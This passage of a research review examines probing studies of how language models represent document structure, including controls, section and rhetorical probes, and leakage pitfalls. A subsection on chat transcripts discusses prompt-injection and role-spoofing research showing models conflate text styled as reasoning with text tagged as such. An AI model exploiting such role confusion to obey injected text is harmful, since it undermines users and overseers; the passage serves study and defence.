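| Web pages | −0.305 (26% less) | −0.326 (28% less) |

Random boundaries alone reduced attention by a fifth or more. Without this control, all three results in the middle column would have looked like evidence that attention follows paragraph structure. Real boundaries had a clearly larger effect than random ones in code and Wikipedia. On web pages, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.059 to +0.093, so we can't tell from this study which effect was larger.

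An appendix applies the same control to a probe. A logistic regression predicted from the hidden states whether a token was in the same paragraph as the token before it. Boundaries are rare, so the study reports balanced accuracy, which gives both answers equal weight and makes 0.5 the score for guessing. These are the averages for the last layer over three training runs:

| Model | Wikipedia | Code | Web pages |
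|---|---|---|---|
| No paragraph numbers | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Random paragraph numbers | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Real paragraph numbers | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

On web pages, the 21-point gain between the top and bottom rows must come from having the extra channel at all, because the model trained with random paragraph numbers did at least as well as the one trained with real numbers. Comparing only those two rows would wrongly credit the gain to the real numbers. Real numbers had a consistent advantage only in code, where they led in every training run from layer 2 onwards. In Wikipedia, their lead at the last layer came almost entirely from one of the three runs.

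Unlike random boundaries, real ones tend to come at a change of topic, which might reduce attention by itself. In line with this, the study found that attention fell less around paragraphs that were more similar in content to their neighbours, and at about the same rate in all three kinds of text. Changes of topic could therefore explain some of the extra effect of real boundaries.

The study also tried a regular grid, in which the paragraph number went up after a fixed number of tokens. It took models trained with real paragraph numbers, replaced those numbers with several substitutes, and measured how well the models predicted text. On code, the loss was 2.383 with the real numbers, 2.480 with the grid, 2.641 with random boundaries and 2.720 with the same number everywhere. The order was the same for the other texts and in every training run. These models had evidently learned to depend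 on where the boundaries were. A grid is useful alongside random boundaries because its boundaries can be predicted from position alone.

Ordinary language models have no separate channel for paragraph numbers, so a probing study would have to adapt the idea, preferably by moving the blank lines in the text itself. Using random boundaries only as labels would achieve little, because the text contains no clue to where they are and any probe would score at chance, as it does with shuffled labels. The researcher could train a probe on normal documents to predict whether neighbouring sentences belong to the same paragraph, then test it on documents where the blank lines have been moved. If the predicted boundaries move with the blank lines, the probe depends on the delimiter, but if they stay where the paragraphs originally ended, it must be using the wording.

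The moved boundaries should preserve paragraph lengths as well as density. Suppose a document has paragraphs of 40, 90, 60 and 110 tokens, with boundaries after tokens 40, 130 and 190. Reordering the lengths as 110, 40, 90 and 60 puts the boundaries after tokens 110, 150 and 240, and preserves the number of paragraphs and their sizes. Each boundary should then move to the nearest sentence end, because a paragraph break in the middle of a sentence is obviously wrong. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* used similar controls to compare chunks cut at section boundaries with chunks of fixed size. It adjusted the fixed size for each document until the average chunk sizes differed by no more than about five tokens, and ended every chunk at the end of a sentence. No cited paper has run the blank-line test on a probe.

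### Labels shuffled within positions

Position is a strong clue to structure, so a probe may score well by using little else from the hidden states. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses two controls to address this problem in models' written reasoning, where the probes predicted whether copying a hidden state into another run would recover the answer.

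The study used 9,120 questions from 25 tasks, and tested each probe only on questions it had not been trained on. One control gave each token position a random label, so all the states at the 40th token, for example, had the same label. The other control shuffled the real labels at each position among questions. The scores below are average AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
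|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real, shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The bottom row shows how well a probe does using position alone, which is barely better than chance. The real probes clearly use something else. They beat the shuffled control on all 25 tasks for both models, although Qwen's margin on a causal judgement task was only 0.042.

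Assigning a random label to each position instead measures how well the probe can memorise positions. In one of Qwen's tasks, which involves keeping track of three objects as people swap them, the probe scored 0.802 with the real labels, 0.711 with a random label per position and 0.532 with shuffled labels. The 0.711 shows only that the probe could memorise positions. The much lower shuffled score shows that position had little to do with the real labels. The shuffled control is therefore better for judging whether position explains a real score.

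The cited studies have not applied this control to document trees, but doing so would be easy. The researcher numbers the headings in each document and shuffles the real depths among all the second headings, all the third headings and so on. Suppose the second headings of four papers have depths 1, 1, 2 and 1. After shuffling, one of them is still a subsection, but probably in a different paper. First headings would nearly all keep a depth of 1, as they should. As in the chain-of-thought study, the researcher has to shuffle separately within each part of the data split.

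Shuffling labels among headings at the same position can fail for late positions. If only one paper has a 60th heading, there is no other label to swap with, so the "shuffled" label is still correct. The researcher can leave such headings out or group neighbouring positions. Distance from the end also matters, since the tenth heading of a short paper may be its last. Grouping headings by both number and relative position would account for this, but the groups would be smaller.

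Shuffling within positions also breaks the links between neighbouring labels, and may produce an outline that jumps from depth 1 to depth 3. Jiang's method avoids this by exchanging whole series of labels. For documents, that would mean giving one paper the complete outline of another with the same number of headings.

Neither method controls for differences between elements at the same position. If some papers have "Participants" as their third heading and others have "Results", a probe can use the wording to tell which is the subsection. The real score would then be higher than the shuffled one even if the model had not related either heading to the rest of the paper.

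### Placebo headings

The retrieval study adds a different kind of control, which keeps a document's structure but makes its content false. The study tested a system that searches for passages that answer a question. In one condition, the researchers put a heading path, such as title > section > subsection, in front of each passage before the system turned the combined text into a vector. The path might help because it describes the passage, but any added text changes the vector and could in principle improve it by accident.

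For the placebo, the researchers shuffled the heading paths within each depth, so that passages received paths from other documents. The false paths had the same format and depth as the true ones and a similar spread of lengths. They also counted the few passages that received a path from their own document.

The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much of the relevant evidence appears in the top ten results and how early it appears. True paths scored 0.0099 higher than the placebo on Wikipedia and 0.0161 higher on computational linguistics papers. The differences are small, but both confidence intervals exclude zero. The placebo scored the same as no path on Wikipedia (0.403) and slightly lower on the papers (0.109 against 0.117). The benefit therefore came from the information in the headings about the passages.

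A probing study could replace the headings in a document with headings of the same depth and similar length from other documents. The tree and its labels would stay the same. For example, if paragraph p3 is under Subsection 2.1, that subsection would still be its parent, but its heading might now be about something unrelated. Buchmann and colleagues name shared words as a possible clue to how two elements are related, and the swap would remove most of them. If a probe's accuracy at identifying parents hardly changed, shared subject matter would not explain its success. The cited studies have used placebo headings only for retrieval.

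The researcher would have to either test the original probe on the altered documents, to measure how much it depended on subject matter, or train a new probe on them, to measure what can still be decoded without subject matter. Generic headings would need to be left out, since swapping one paper's "Methods" for another's changes nothing.

A fall in accuracy would be harder to interpret. People also use subject matter to work out which heading a paragraph belongs under, and a model that does the same may still represent the document's structure well. The altered documents would also read strangely, which could disturb the hidden states in other ways.

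### Choosing a control

Each control tests one rival explanation for a high score, so a study usually needs more than one control. The last column shows which controls researchers have already run and which are only proposals.

| Rival explanation | Control | Used in the cited studies? |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorised headings | Random label for each heading string | No |
| The element's own wording or length is enough | Atomic control | Yes, by Buchmann and colleagues |
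| The choice of words is enough | Baseline on word frequencies | Yes, in *Knowing Before Answering*, but not for document trees |
| Position is enough | Real labels shuffled within each position | Only on written reasoning, in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* |
| The architecture and embeddings are enough | Random-weights control | Yes, by Buchmann and colleagues |
| An extra channel for boundaries is enough, whatever it contains | Random boundaries of matched density | Yes, in *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* |
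| The probe only detects blank lines | Blank lines moved to other sentence ends | No |
| Shared subject matter is enough | Placebo headings | Only for retrieval, in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* |

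## What have probes found in trained models?

Most probing studies of trained models ran few of these controls, and some ran none, so the evidence is much stronger for some kinds of structure than for others.

### Sections and headings

The fullest evidence on sections and headings still comes from Buchmann and colleagues. They probed the encoders of LED (162 million parameters) and LongT5 (220 million) on 2,499 research papers. They also ran the atomic and random-weights controls. The table gives accuracy in percent.

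| Task | Constant guess | LED | LED, atomic | LED, random weights | LongT5 | LongT5, atomic | LongT5, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node type | 40 | 93.98 | 92.75 | 88.21 | 95.28 | 91.84 | 88.21 |
| Position | 33 | 86.05 | 65.53 | 56.44 | 91.95 | 61.05 | 57.97 |
| Tree depth | 39 | 84.12 | 82.41 | 73.76 | 87.88 | 78.90 | 73.40 |
| Sibling | 50 | 64.93 | 60.26 | 58.36 | 65.85 | 50.79 | 57.41 |
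| Parent predecessor | 50 | 85.68 | 84.82 | 82.90 | 86.13 | 83.77 | 81.54 |
| Ancestor | 50 | 89.53 | 87.30 | 86.73 | 89.38 | 86.60 | 84.81 |
| Structural (path length) | 20 | 41.49 | 40.64 | 35.33 | 42.97 | 34.68 | 33.49 |

On all seven tasks, both models did best with trained weights and the whole document. Buchmann and colleagues conclude that the models learned to represent document structure during pre-training, but the support for this varies a lot between tasks.

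The evidence is strongest for an element's position among its siblings, where the document added 20.5 points for LED and 30.9 for LongT5. How far into the paper each element comes probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because LongT5 receives only the distances between tokens, and LED's random copy keeps the trained position embeddings but reaches only 56.44%. The neighbouring element is a more likely shortcut. A paragraph right after a heading is usually the first in its section, and one right before a heading is usually the last. Both encoders read in both directions, so a paragraph's first and last tokens can carry information about what lies on either side. The result is good evidence that the models relate an element to its surroundings, but perhaps only to the elements next to it.

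The evidence is much weaker for hierarchy. When LED read the elements in their document instead of separately, the probe's score rose by only 0.9 points on parent predecessor and 2.2 on ancestor, so a probe can get most of the score without the document. This is partly because the linear probe scores each element on its own, so it can recognise the two types but can hardly check that the elements belong together. Types alone would be enough for a high score if many of the "no" pairs had implausible types, such as a paragraph as the parent of a heading. Buchmann and colleagues balanced the labels but don't describe matching the types.

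The 0.9 points may also be partly noise. Each score would have a standard error of about 0.3 points if all the test pairs were independent, but pairs from the same paper are not, so the real error is probably larger.

Buchmann and colleagues were surprised that scores were so much lower for the sibling task than for the parent predecessor task, since knowing both parents is enough to tell whether two elements are siblings. But the linear probe can't compare the two parents, even if each element's vector encodes its parent perfectly. The same limit affects path length, where the probe can add the two elements' depths but can't easily find where their paths meet.

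LongT5's atomic score on the sibling task is oddly low at 50.79%, almost exactly chance and well below the 57.41% from random weights. According to Buchmann and colleagues, the probe on the random copy relied on the input embeddings. The atomic probe could also have used these but put all its weight on the last layer, so it probably trained badly. The document's contribution to this task may therefore be closer to 8 points than to the 15 implied by the table.

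The paper's text also misreports one comparison. It says LED's advantage over random weights is smallest on node type, at 2.7 points. In the table, the advantage on node type is 5.8 points. The smallest is 2.8 points, on parent predecessor, and the advantage on ancestor is almost as small. Training therefore helped LED least on two of the tasks that are supposed to measure hierarchy.

Buchmann and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang's control tasks as a model for the atomic control, but they didn't run a task with random labels. Some of the accuracy on node type and tree depth could therefore come from the probe memorising common headings.

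Both models are also old. Buchmann and colleagues say their method would work on left-to-right models such as LLaMA, given enough computing power, but nobody seems to have published results from applying it to one.

The closest recent work is *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which trained linear probes for depth and pairwise distance on language models as they solved problems that involved moving through an artificial tree. The probes reliably found both properties in a small number of dimensions, and found similar but weaker structure in written mathematical reasoning. This makes it plausible that a modern model could represent a document's hierarchy. However, a model has to track the tree to solve these problems, whereas it can often predict the next word of an article without tracking how deeply the current heading is nested.

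### Position among sentences

A probe's success can also depend on how the model represents word order. In *Give it Space!*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained four small encoders that differed in how they did this. Each had six layers and learned to fill in masked words by training on about 22 billion tokens of web text.

- The absolute model added a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings.
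- The relative model adjusted attention according to the distance between two tokens.
- The rotary model rotated the vectors inside attention by an angle that depends on position, as many current language models do.
- The split model kept 48 numbers of each hidden state for absolute position and 720 for everything else, and used only the 720 to predict words. It also had the relative adjustment to attention.

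Lequeu and colleagues then fitted three linear regressions to each token's hidden state. One predicted how far the token was through the document. Another predicted the number of its segment, counting a new segment after every newline or sentence-ending punctuation mark. The last predicted how far the token was through its own segment. The documents were 500 blocks of 512 tokens from Wikipedia, 400 for training and 100 for testing. These are the R² values by layer, averaged over five runs:

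| Target | Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in document | Absolute | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| | Relative | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| | Rotary | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| | Split | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | – |
| Segment number | Absolute | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| | Relative | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
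| | Rotary | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| | Split | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | – |
| Place in segment | Absolute | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| | Relative | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| | Rotary | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| | Split | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 | – |

Lequeu and colleagues conclude that only the models with absolute positions reliably encode document structure. The segment scores are weak evidence for this, because a token's segment number rises steadily with its place in the document. A probe given only that place could predict the segment number well, and the scores for the two never differ by more than 0.06. At layer 0, the absolute model scores 0.94 on segment number but only 0.20 on place in segment, as expected if the probe were estimating segment number from the token's place in the document.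 A conditional probe with that place as a baseline would show whether the hidden states contain any further information about segments.

The split model provides better evidence of real segments. When Lequeu and colleagues plotted the positional part of its hidden states in two dimensions, tokens from the same sentence formed clusters that moved further apart with depth. Position alone would spread the tokens evenly, so the clusters must also reflect other information. In another version of the model, they prevented the positional and semantic parts from mixing in the feed-forward network, and the structure did not appear. This suggests that the model marks segments by combining position with cues such as full stops.

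Probes predict a token's place in its segment reasonably well from all four models, including the rotary model. In the split model, this information is almost entirely in the semantic part, which scores up to 0.76, while the positional part never exceeds 0.06. A model can therefore represent a token's position in a sentence without representing its position in the document well.

The last layer of the absolute model loses most of its positional information. For place in document, the score falls from 0.82 to 0.24. (This is the table's figure. The paper's text gives 0.34, but 0.24 fits better with the 0.23 for segment number.) Lequeu and colleagues attribute the loss to the training objective, since the last layer has to prepare to predict a word, and positional information takes up space that could be used for this. To test this, they trained another split model that used all 768 numbers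 for prediction. Its positional scores were similar to the original split model's up to layer 4, but fell sharply at layer 5, while the original's did not.

The comparison supports their explanation, but less strongly than it appears to. In the original split model, nothing depends on the positional part of the last layer, so training never changes the weights that write to it. The information may remain there only because each layer adds to the output of the previous one. Anyone who probes only the last layer of such a model could wrongly conclude that the model never represented position.

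These results may not apply to current language models. The encoders were small and could process only 512 tokens. Their attention was also bidirectional, which by itself doesn't indicate how much text precedes a token. Left-to-right attention can provide some of this information because later tokens have more tokens to attend to. The rotary encoder's low scores are therefore weak evidence about left-to-right models with rotary encoding.

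### What a paragraph break reveals

A left-to-right model computes the hidden state at a paragraph break from the text up to that point, but this state may contain information about what the model is likely to write next. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model. They had the model write a million texts, split them at each blank line, and studied the hidden states of the token that encodes it.

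One method was to copy the token's hidden states at every layer into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model continue from there. The other was to train a linear map from the hidden states to a vector of 1,024 numbers that summarised the next paragraph. A separate model, SONAR, produced these summary vectors and could turn a predicted vector back into text.

Pochinkov and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between text embeddings of the results and the real next paragraph. An empty prompt with nothing copied into it scored 0.20. Copying the hidden states raised this to 0.43, and the linear map reached 0.55. For comparison, giving the model the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, and letting it write the paragraph again with the full context scored 0.82.

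GPT-4o-mini also graded the texts. The linear map was better at recovering the subject, with 76% of its reconstructions on a related subject or closer, compared with 43% for the copied hidden states. Copying sometimes recovered more of the content. 15% of its reconstructions shared moderately specific details with the real paragraph, compared with 3% for the linear map.

These comparisons leave out an important baseline, which is how well one could guess the next paragraph from the previous ones. Neighbouring paragraphs usually have related subjects, and the grading counted history and archaeology as related. A hidden state that encoded only the subject of the text so far could therefore score well. A linear map from a summary of the preceding text to a summary of the next paragraph would have been a fairer comparison than an empty prompt.

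Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when information about the next paragraph appears, using a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, and pairs of paragraphs on unrelated subjects. They copied hidden states from tokens before, at and after the paragraph break, then compared the resulting continuations with the second paragraph. Across 20 pairs, the average similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. In one pair, which moved from blockchain to Mayan architecture, the second subject became prominent only at the blank line.

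In this test, the subject of the earlier paragraph can't explain the result. Information about the next paragraph seems to become prominent at the break, and in a related test the layers between about 60% and 80% of the way through the model had the most influence on the new subject. Pochinkov and colleagues describe the model as "relatively myopic", meaning it prepares mostly for the current paragraph. But their method can't show that information about the second subject was absent earlier. A model continuing from the middle of a paragraph will normally finish that paragraph first, even if its hidden states already contain the next subject, so a trained probe for the second subject would be a better test.

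Another test used a linear map to predict an outline of the whole text from the model's activations at the newline after the user's request. The predicted outlines matched the real ones at least moderately on subject in 54% of cases, but only 24% shared even minimal detail with them. The request already named the subject, so these results are weak evidence that the model represents the structure of a text before writing it.

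### Rhetorical structure

Probes for rhetorical structure have a longer history. Most use Rhetorical Structure Theory, which divides a text into clause-like units and joins them into a tree. Each join has a relation, such as elaboration or cause, and usually one of the joined parts is the nucleus, meaning the more important one.

Koto and colleagues tested seven models from 2018 to 2020. The tasks included predicting the relation between two passages, identifying the nucleus and choosing the right connective, such as "but" or "because". The probe had a hidden layer. This table compares the first layer with the best layer for RoBERTa, which reads in both directions, and GPT-2, which reads from left to right. The scores for always guessing the same label come from the paper's label counts.

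| Task | Constant guess | RoBERTa, layer 1 | RoBERTa, best layer | GPT-2, layer 1 | GPT-2, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connective | 20% | 46% | 54% | 47% | 52% |
| Nucleus | 59% | 72% | 79% | 72% | 77% |
| Relation | about 37% | 55% | 61% | 55% | 60% |

The probes clearly beat guessing, but most of their advantage was already present at the first layer. On relations, the probe on GPT-2's first layer scored about 18 points above a constant guess, and the best layer added only 5 more, probably because many relations are easy to guess from individual words. Koto and colleagues didn't run controls with random weights or random labels, so the scores don't show how much the models' training contributed.

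On a harder task, the probe had to restore the order of three to seven shuffled sentences. The best model's predicted order had a rank correlation of only about 0.4 with the real order, and performance fell with more sentences. The models seemed to capture relations between neighbouring passages much better than the organisation of a longer text.

The gap between the two kinds of model was widest on the task of dividing a text into its basic units, where RoBERTa's best F1 score was 0.92 and GPT-2's was 0.42. This may be partly because a left-to-right model like GPT-2 has no access to the text after a possible boundary. Other factors must also matter, because BERT uses the text on both sides and reached only 0.56.

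Huber and Carenini (2022), in *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tried to recover whole trees without training a probe. They assumed that two units are closely related if the attention between them is strong, and used standard parsing algorithms to find the tree that best fit the attention weights. They did this for every attention head in BERT and in BART's encoder, then reported the best head. They built constituency trees, which group neighbouring passages into larger ones, and dependency trees, which attach each unit to another unit. The table shows how well the trees matched human annotations in a collection of newspaper articles and in another with 12 genres.

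| Source of the tree | News, constituency | News, dependency | 12 genres, constituency | 12 genres, dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 35.7 | 45.3 | 33.0 | 45.2 |
| BERT, random weights | 25.5 | 13.3 | 23.2 | 12.4 |
| BART | 39.1 | 41.7 | 31.8 | 41.8 |
| BART, random weights | 25.3 | 12.5 | 23.2 | 12.2 |
| Same shape for every text | 9.3 | 40.4 | 9.4 | 41.7 |
| Supervised parser | 72.0 | 71.2 | 58.6 | 56.7 |

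Huber and Carenini say that the trained models beat simple baselines by a wide margin, but this depends on the baseline. For constituency trees, the trained models do beat a tree that always branches to the right by a wide margin, but the random copies also beat it easily, and training adds 9 to 14 points over those copies. Training seems to help much more with dependency trees, where it adds about 30 points. But a chain that links each unit to the one before it does almost as well as the trained models, and BART beats it by only 0.1 points on the second collection. Huber and Carenini also found that BERT's and BART's dependency trees looked a lot like chains, so the attention may mostly reflect which units are next to each other.

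The choice of head probably also makes the models look better than they are. BERT has 144 heads, and the researchers seem to have picked the best one using the test documents, so it will tend to do better on those documents than on new texts.

Each of these results would look quite different with only one baseline. The dependency trees look impressive compared with the random-weights baseline but almost trivial compared with the chain. For document trees, a similarly simple baseline would attach every paragraph to the most recent heading.

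More recent studies use left-to-right models. Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, probed 23 of them in 13 languages. They mapped the labels from four theories of discourse onto 17 shared relations. Their probe used attention weights instead of hidden states. For each attention head, its input was the strongest attention within each of the two passages and the strongest attention between them. A network with one hidden layer predicted the relation from these values.

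Larger models generally did better. The probe on Llama 3 3B scored 49.1%, and the best probe, on the multilingual model Aya-23-35B, scored about 58%. Eichin and colleagues compare these scores with 47.9% for DisCoDisCo, an earlier system that they fine-tuned on all the languages together. But DisCoDisCo scored 17.8 points higher when they trained a separate copy for each dataset, which is better than every probe. For most of the data, probe accuracy rose quickly in the early layers, levelled off around layers 10 to 15, and fell somewhat in later layers.

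It is impressive that such a crude summary of attention predicts relations at all, but it isn't clear what the probe relies on. The strongest attention between two passages may depend on their lengths, their distance apart or a connective such as "because". Eichin and colleagues note that relations are considerably easier to classify when the text contains a connective. Probing a copy of each model with random weights would help distinguish the effects of length and distance from what the model learned. Scoring relations without connectives separately would show whether the probe depends on connectives.

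Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) tested connectives more directly in *For What Reason?*, although only in short sentences. They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to choose between "able" and "unable" in sentences like "Lena studied hard, yet she was ____ to pass the exam." The answer here is "unable", but "She breaks rules, yet she was" calls for "able", so the connective alone doesn't determine the answer. Adding "not" to the first clause also reverses it. Without examples, Llama had an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80.

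Bhattacharyya and Wein trained probes to predict the answer and whether the first clause was positive or negative, but not the relation itself. Most of their evidence about the relation comes from swapping hidden states between sentences. Swaps at "so" or "yet" changed the answer in early and middle layers, while swaps at the last token began to change the answer around layer 15 of 32. They take this to mean that the model first processes the connective locally and later combines it with the rest of the sentence. This could be an important step in representing rhetorical structure, but a sentence with two clauses has no tree to recover.

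Li and Carenini (2025), in *BeDiscovER*, tested models such as GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on 52 datasets and found that they struggled to classify rhetorical relations. Stronger models now exist, and the benchmark tests only models' answers. A probe might succeed where a model answers wrongly, especially since the labels follow conventions that even trained annotators find hard to apply consistently.

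### Turns in a chat transcript

A chat transcript is also a structured document. Special tags mark each segment as the user's message, the model's private reasoning, its answer or the output of a tool, such as a web page. Identifying a token's segment is much like identifying a paragraph's section, except that current models are trained extensively with these tags.

Ordinary transcripts make poor training data for a probe meant to detect role tags, because user messages and a model's reasoning differ in style, and the probe could learn to recognise the style instead of the tags. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, avoided this by putting each passage of web text inside each of five kinds of tag. The words were the same for every label, so only the tags could help the probe during training.

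They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the answers. When they removed all the tags, the figure for the reasoning was still 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, it was 85%, and the probe gave the same text a 2% probability of being from the user.

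The probe had learned from tags alone, but on real conversations its predictions matched the style of the text rather than the tags when the two conflicted. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" as the same feature, and that the boundaries between tags don't exist in its hidden states.

The experiment supports the claim that the two overlap, but not the claim that the boundaries are missing. Style didn't vary with the labels in training, so training didn't penalize the probe for using directions that also respond to style. The hidden states might contain another direction that responds only to the tags. To look for it, a researcher could train a probe on real messages and reasoning in every combination of style and tag, with the tag as the label. If that probe still failed on new conversations, the case for missing boundaries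 would be much stronger.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) removes style differently, by filling its training conversations with random tokens. The probe has to distinguish tool output from messages by the user or the model. Each turn has a random length, with a median of 40 tokens, and the order of the turns is partly random. The probe can't learn anything from the meaning of random text, but some cues remain besides the tags around a segment. For example, tool output always follows a tool call, so a probe could also use the kind of segment that came before. As with the web passages, style plays no part in training, so the probe may still respond to style in real conversations.

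## What else could a high score be reading?

In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the probe could learn only from role tags, but its predictions later followed the style of the text. Probes for document structure can go wrong in a similar way, because headings and paragraphs differ in wording, length and position as well as in their place in the tree. A high score that comes from wording, length or position is a false positive, because it isn't evidence that the model represents the tree.

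### Heading wording and numbering

Many headings reveal their function without any context. *Large-scale dataset of automatically classified rhetorical sections in scientific papers* (Verdi, Dalsgaard and Sinatra, 2026) labels the sections of 15.6 million papers with simple rules and no language model. The rules first match common titles such as "methods", then patterns such as "study design". A heading that matches nothing usually gets the label of the last labelled heading before it. Compared with the majority vote of human annotators, the rules had an F1 score of 0.91 for conclusions and 0.79 for methods. A probe that labels these sections equally well may have learned only the usual titles.

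The rules found only 9% of literature reviews, because authors often give these sections descriptive titles. Such titles are a better test of a probe. A researcher can run similar rules on the test set and report the probe's accuracy separately for the headings the rules misclassify.

How useful this shortcut is also depends on the collection. Thelwall (2019), in *The Rhetorical Structure of Science?*, examined over a million articles and found that no heading was close to universal in any broad field. Some humanities articles had no headings.

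Section numbers are an even easier cue for depth, since "2.1" has two parts and "2.1.3" has three. A baseline that counts the parts will show how well the numbers alone predict depth. A researcher who deletes the numbers from headings should also delete them from tables of contents and from cross-references such as "see Section 2.1". Replacing the headings with a neutral word would remove their wording too, but a lower score afterwards would be as hard to interpret as one obtained with placebo headings.

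### Delimiters

A delimiter can show both where an element begins and what kind of element it is. To separate these effects, Buchmann and colleagues trained one version of LED with the same marker before every element and another with a marker that gave the element's depth. Both had 15,000 steps of further training on the probing papers, so the markers are the main difference between them. The table gives probe accuracy in percent.

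| Task | Same marker everywhere | Marker for depth |
|---|---|---|
| Tree depth | 85.64 | 99.96 |
| Node type | 94.15 | 99.78 |
| Structural (path length) | 40.68 | 51.22 |
| Position | 87.13 | 89.59 |
| Sibling | 65.87 | 67.41 |
| Parent predecessor | 86.30 | 87.64 |

The depth marker almost completely solves the first two tasks but hardly helps with siblings, because two elements at the same depth can still have different parents. Hash signs and HTML heading tags probably have a similar effect.

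A researcher can detect this shortcut by training a classifier on the delimiters alone. The simplest way to remove it is to put the same delimiter before every element, which still shows the model where elements begin. In a task about paragraph boundaries, however, the blank lines themselves reveal the answer, so the researcher has to remove or move them.

### Length, position and section order

Headings are usually much shorter than paragraphs, so a probe for node type needs a baseline classifier that uses only the number of tokens. Matching the lengths is one way to remove this cue. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, matched questions from language-model benchmarks with ordinary user requests by length. The median was 248 characters for the questions and 113 for the requests before matching. Devbunova sorted the questions into 30 bins by length and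 drew the same number of requests for each bin, which left 1,076 of each.

Matching elements by length would work well for section and subsection headings. But headings and paragraphs overlap so little in length that matching them would leave only unusual examples. With a left-to-right model, the researcher could instead probe an early token, such as the third, whose hidden state can't contain the element's full length.

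Position helps predict depth, and shuffling labels within each position shows how much. It can also help predict section labels, because many research papers follow a fixed order from introduction to methods, results and discussion. Verdi and colleagues used this order in their rules, which assigned every unmatched heading between "Methods" and "Results" to methods. A probe could do much the same by estimating how far into the paper a heading appears.

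Some journals print the methods at the end, so their papers are a good test of whether a probe relies on the usual order of sections. If it labels those methods sections as discussion or conclusion, it does. Training on papers with both orders would make order a less useful cue. Rearranging the sections of ordinary papers would too, but the text would then refer to results that the reader hasn't seen yet.

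### Related examples in the training and test sets

Splitting the data by document prevents a probe from scoring well just because test paragraphs resemble their neighbours in the training data. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, shows how large this effect can be. Its dataset has several questions about each scientist. On the language model Mistral, a multilayer probe scored 0.867 with a random split, but 0.681 when all the questions about a scientist were on the same side of the split. A second method dropped only from 0.846 to 0.824. The random split therefore made the multilayer probe look slightly better than the second method, although it did much worse on scientists who weren't in its training data.

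A leak can also push a score below chance. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a probe that predicted whether a person had preferred or rejected a model's reply. The replies came in pairs from the same conversation, one preferred and one rejected, and 74% of test replies had their partner in the training set. The probe tended to give each test reply its partner's label, which was always wrong, and scored 21.75%. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a similar case, in which accuracy at one layer was 24.4% with a leaky split and 56% with a proper one. The same can happen with a probe for siblings if the researcher matches each sibling pair with a similar non-sibling pair, then puts one in the training set and the other in the test set.

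Splitting by document isn't always enough, because collections often contain near-copies. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of old Polish texts, checked what share of each test document's five-word sequences also occurred in the training set. Even after the usual removal of duplicates, the share was at least 90% for 51 of 2,944 test documents. These included newspaper issues that a library had catalogued twice and different scans of the same book. *Wieszcz-XIX* then moved every test document with a share of 50% or more into the training set and repeated the check until none remained. Preprints and their published versions could cause the same problem in a collection of research papers.

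Phrases can appear in both the training and test sets even when no whole text does. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a test set that held out whole families of examples. No test text appeared in the training set, but all 114,321 test examples contained a phrase that did, and that phrase determined the label. Splitting by document likewise leaves headings such as "Methods" in both sets. Leakage is common outside probing too. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found leaks affecting 294 papers across 17 fields.

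### Nesting depth as a count

Some labels sound more structural than they are. The depth of a position in a string of brackets is the number of brackets still open there. In an example from *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), the depths in `([{}])` are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The obvious way to track them is with a stack, a list that gains an item when a bracket opens and loses its last item when one closes. But the depth after *t* tokens is also

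depth(*t*) = opening brackets so far − closing brackets so far

Jiang checked this equation at 17,844 positions and found no errors. The equation means a model can get the depth right without knowing which bracket is inside which. For example, `([` and `[(` have different stacks but the same depth.

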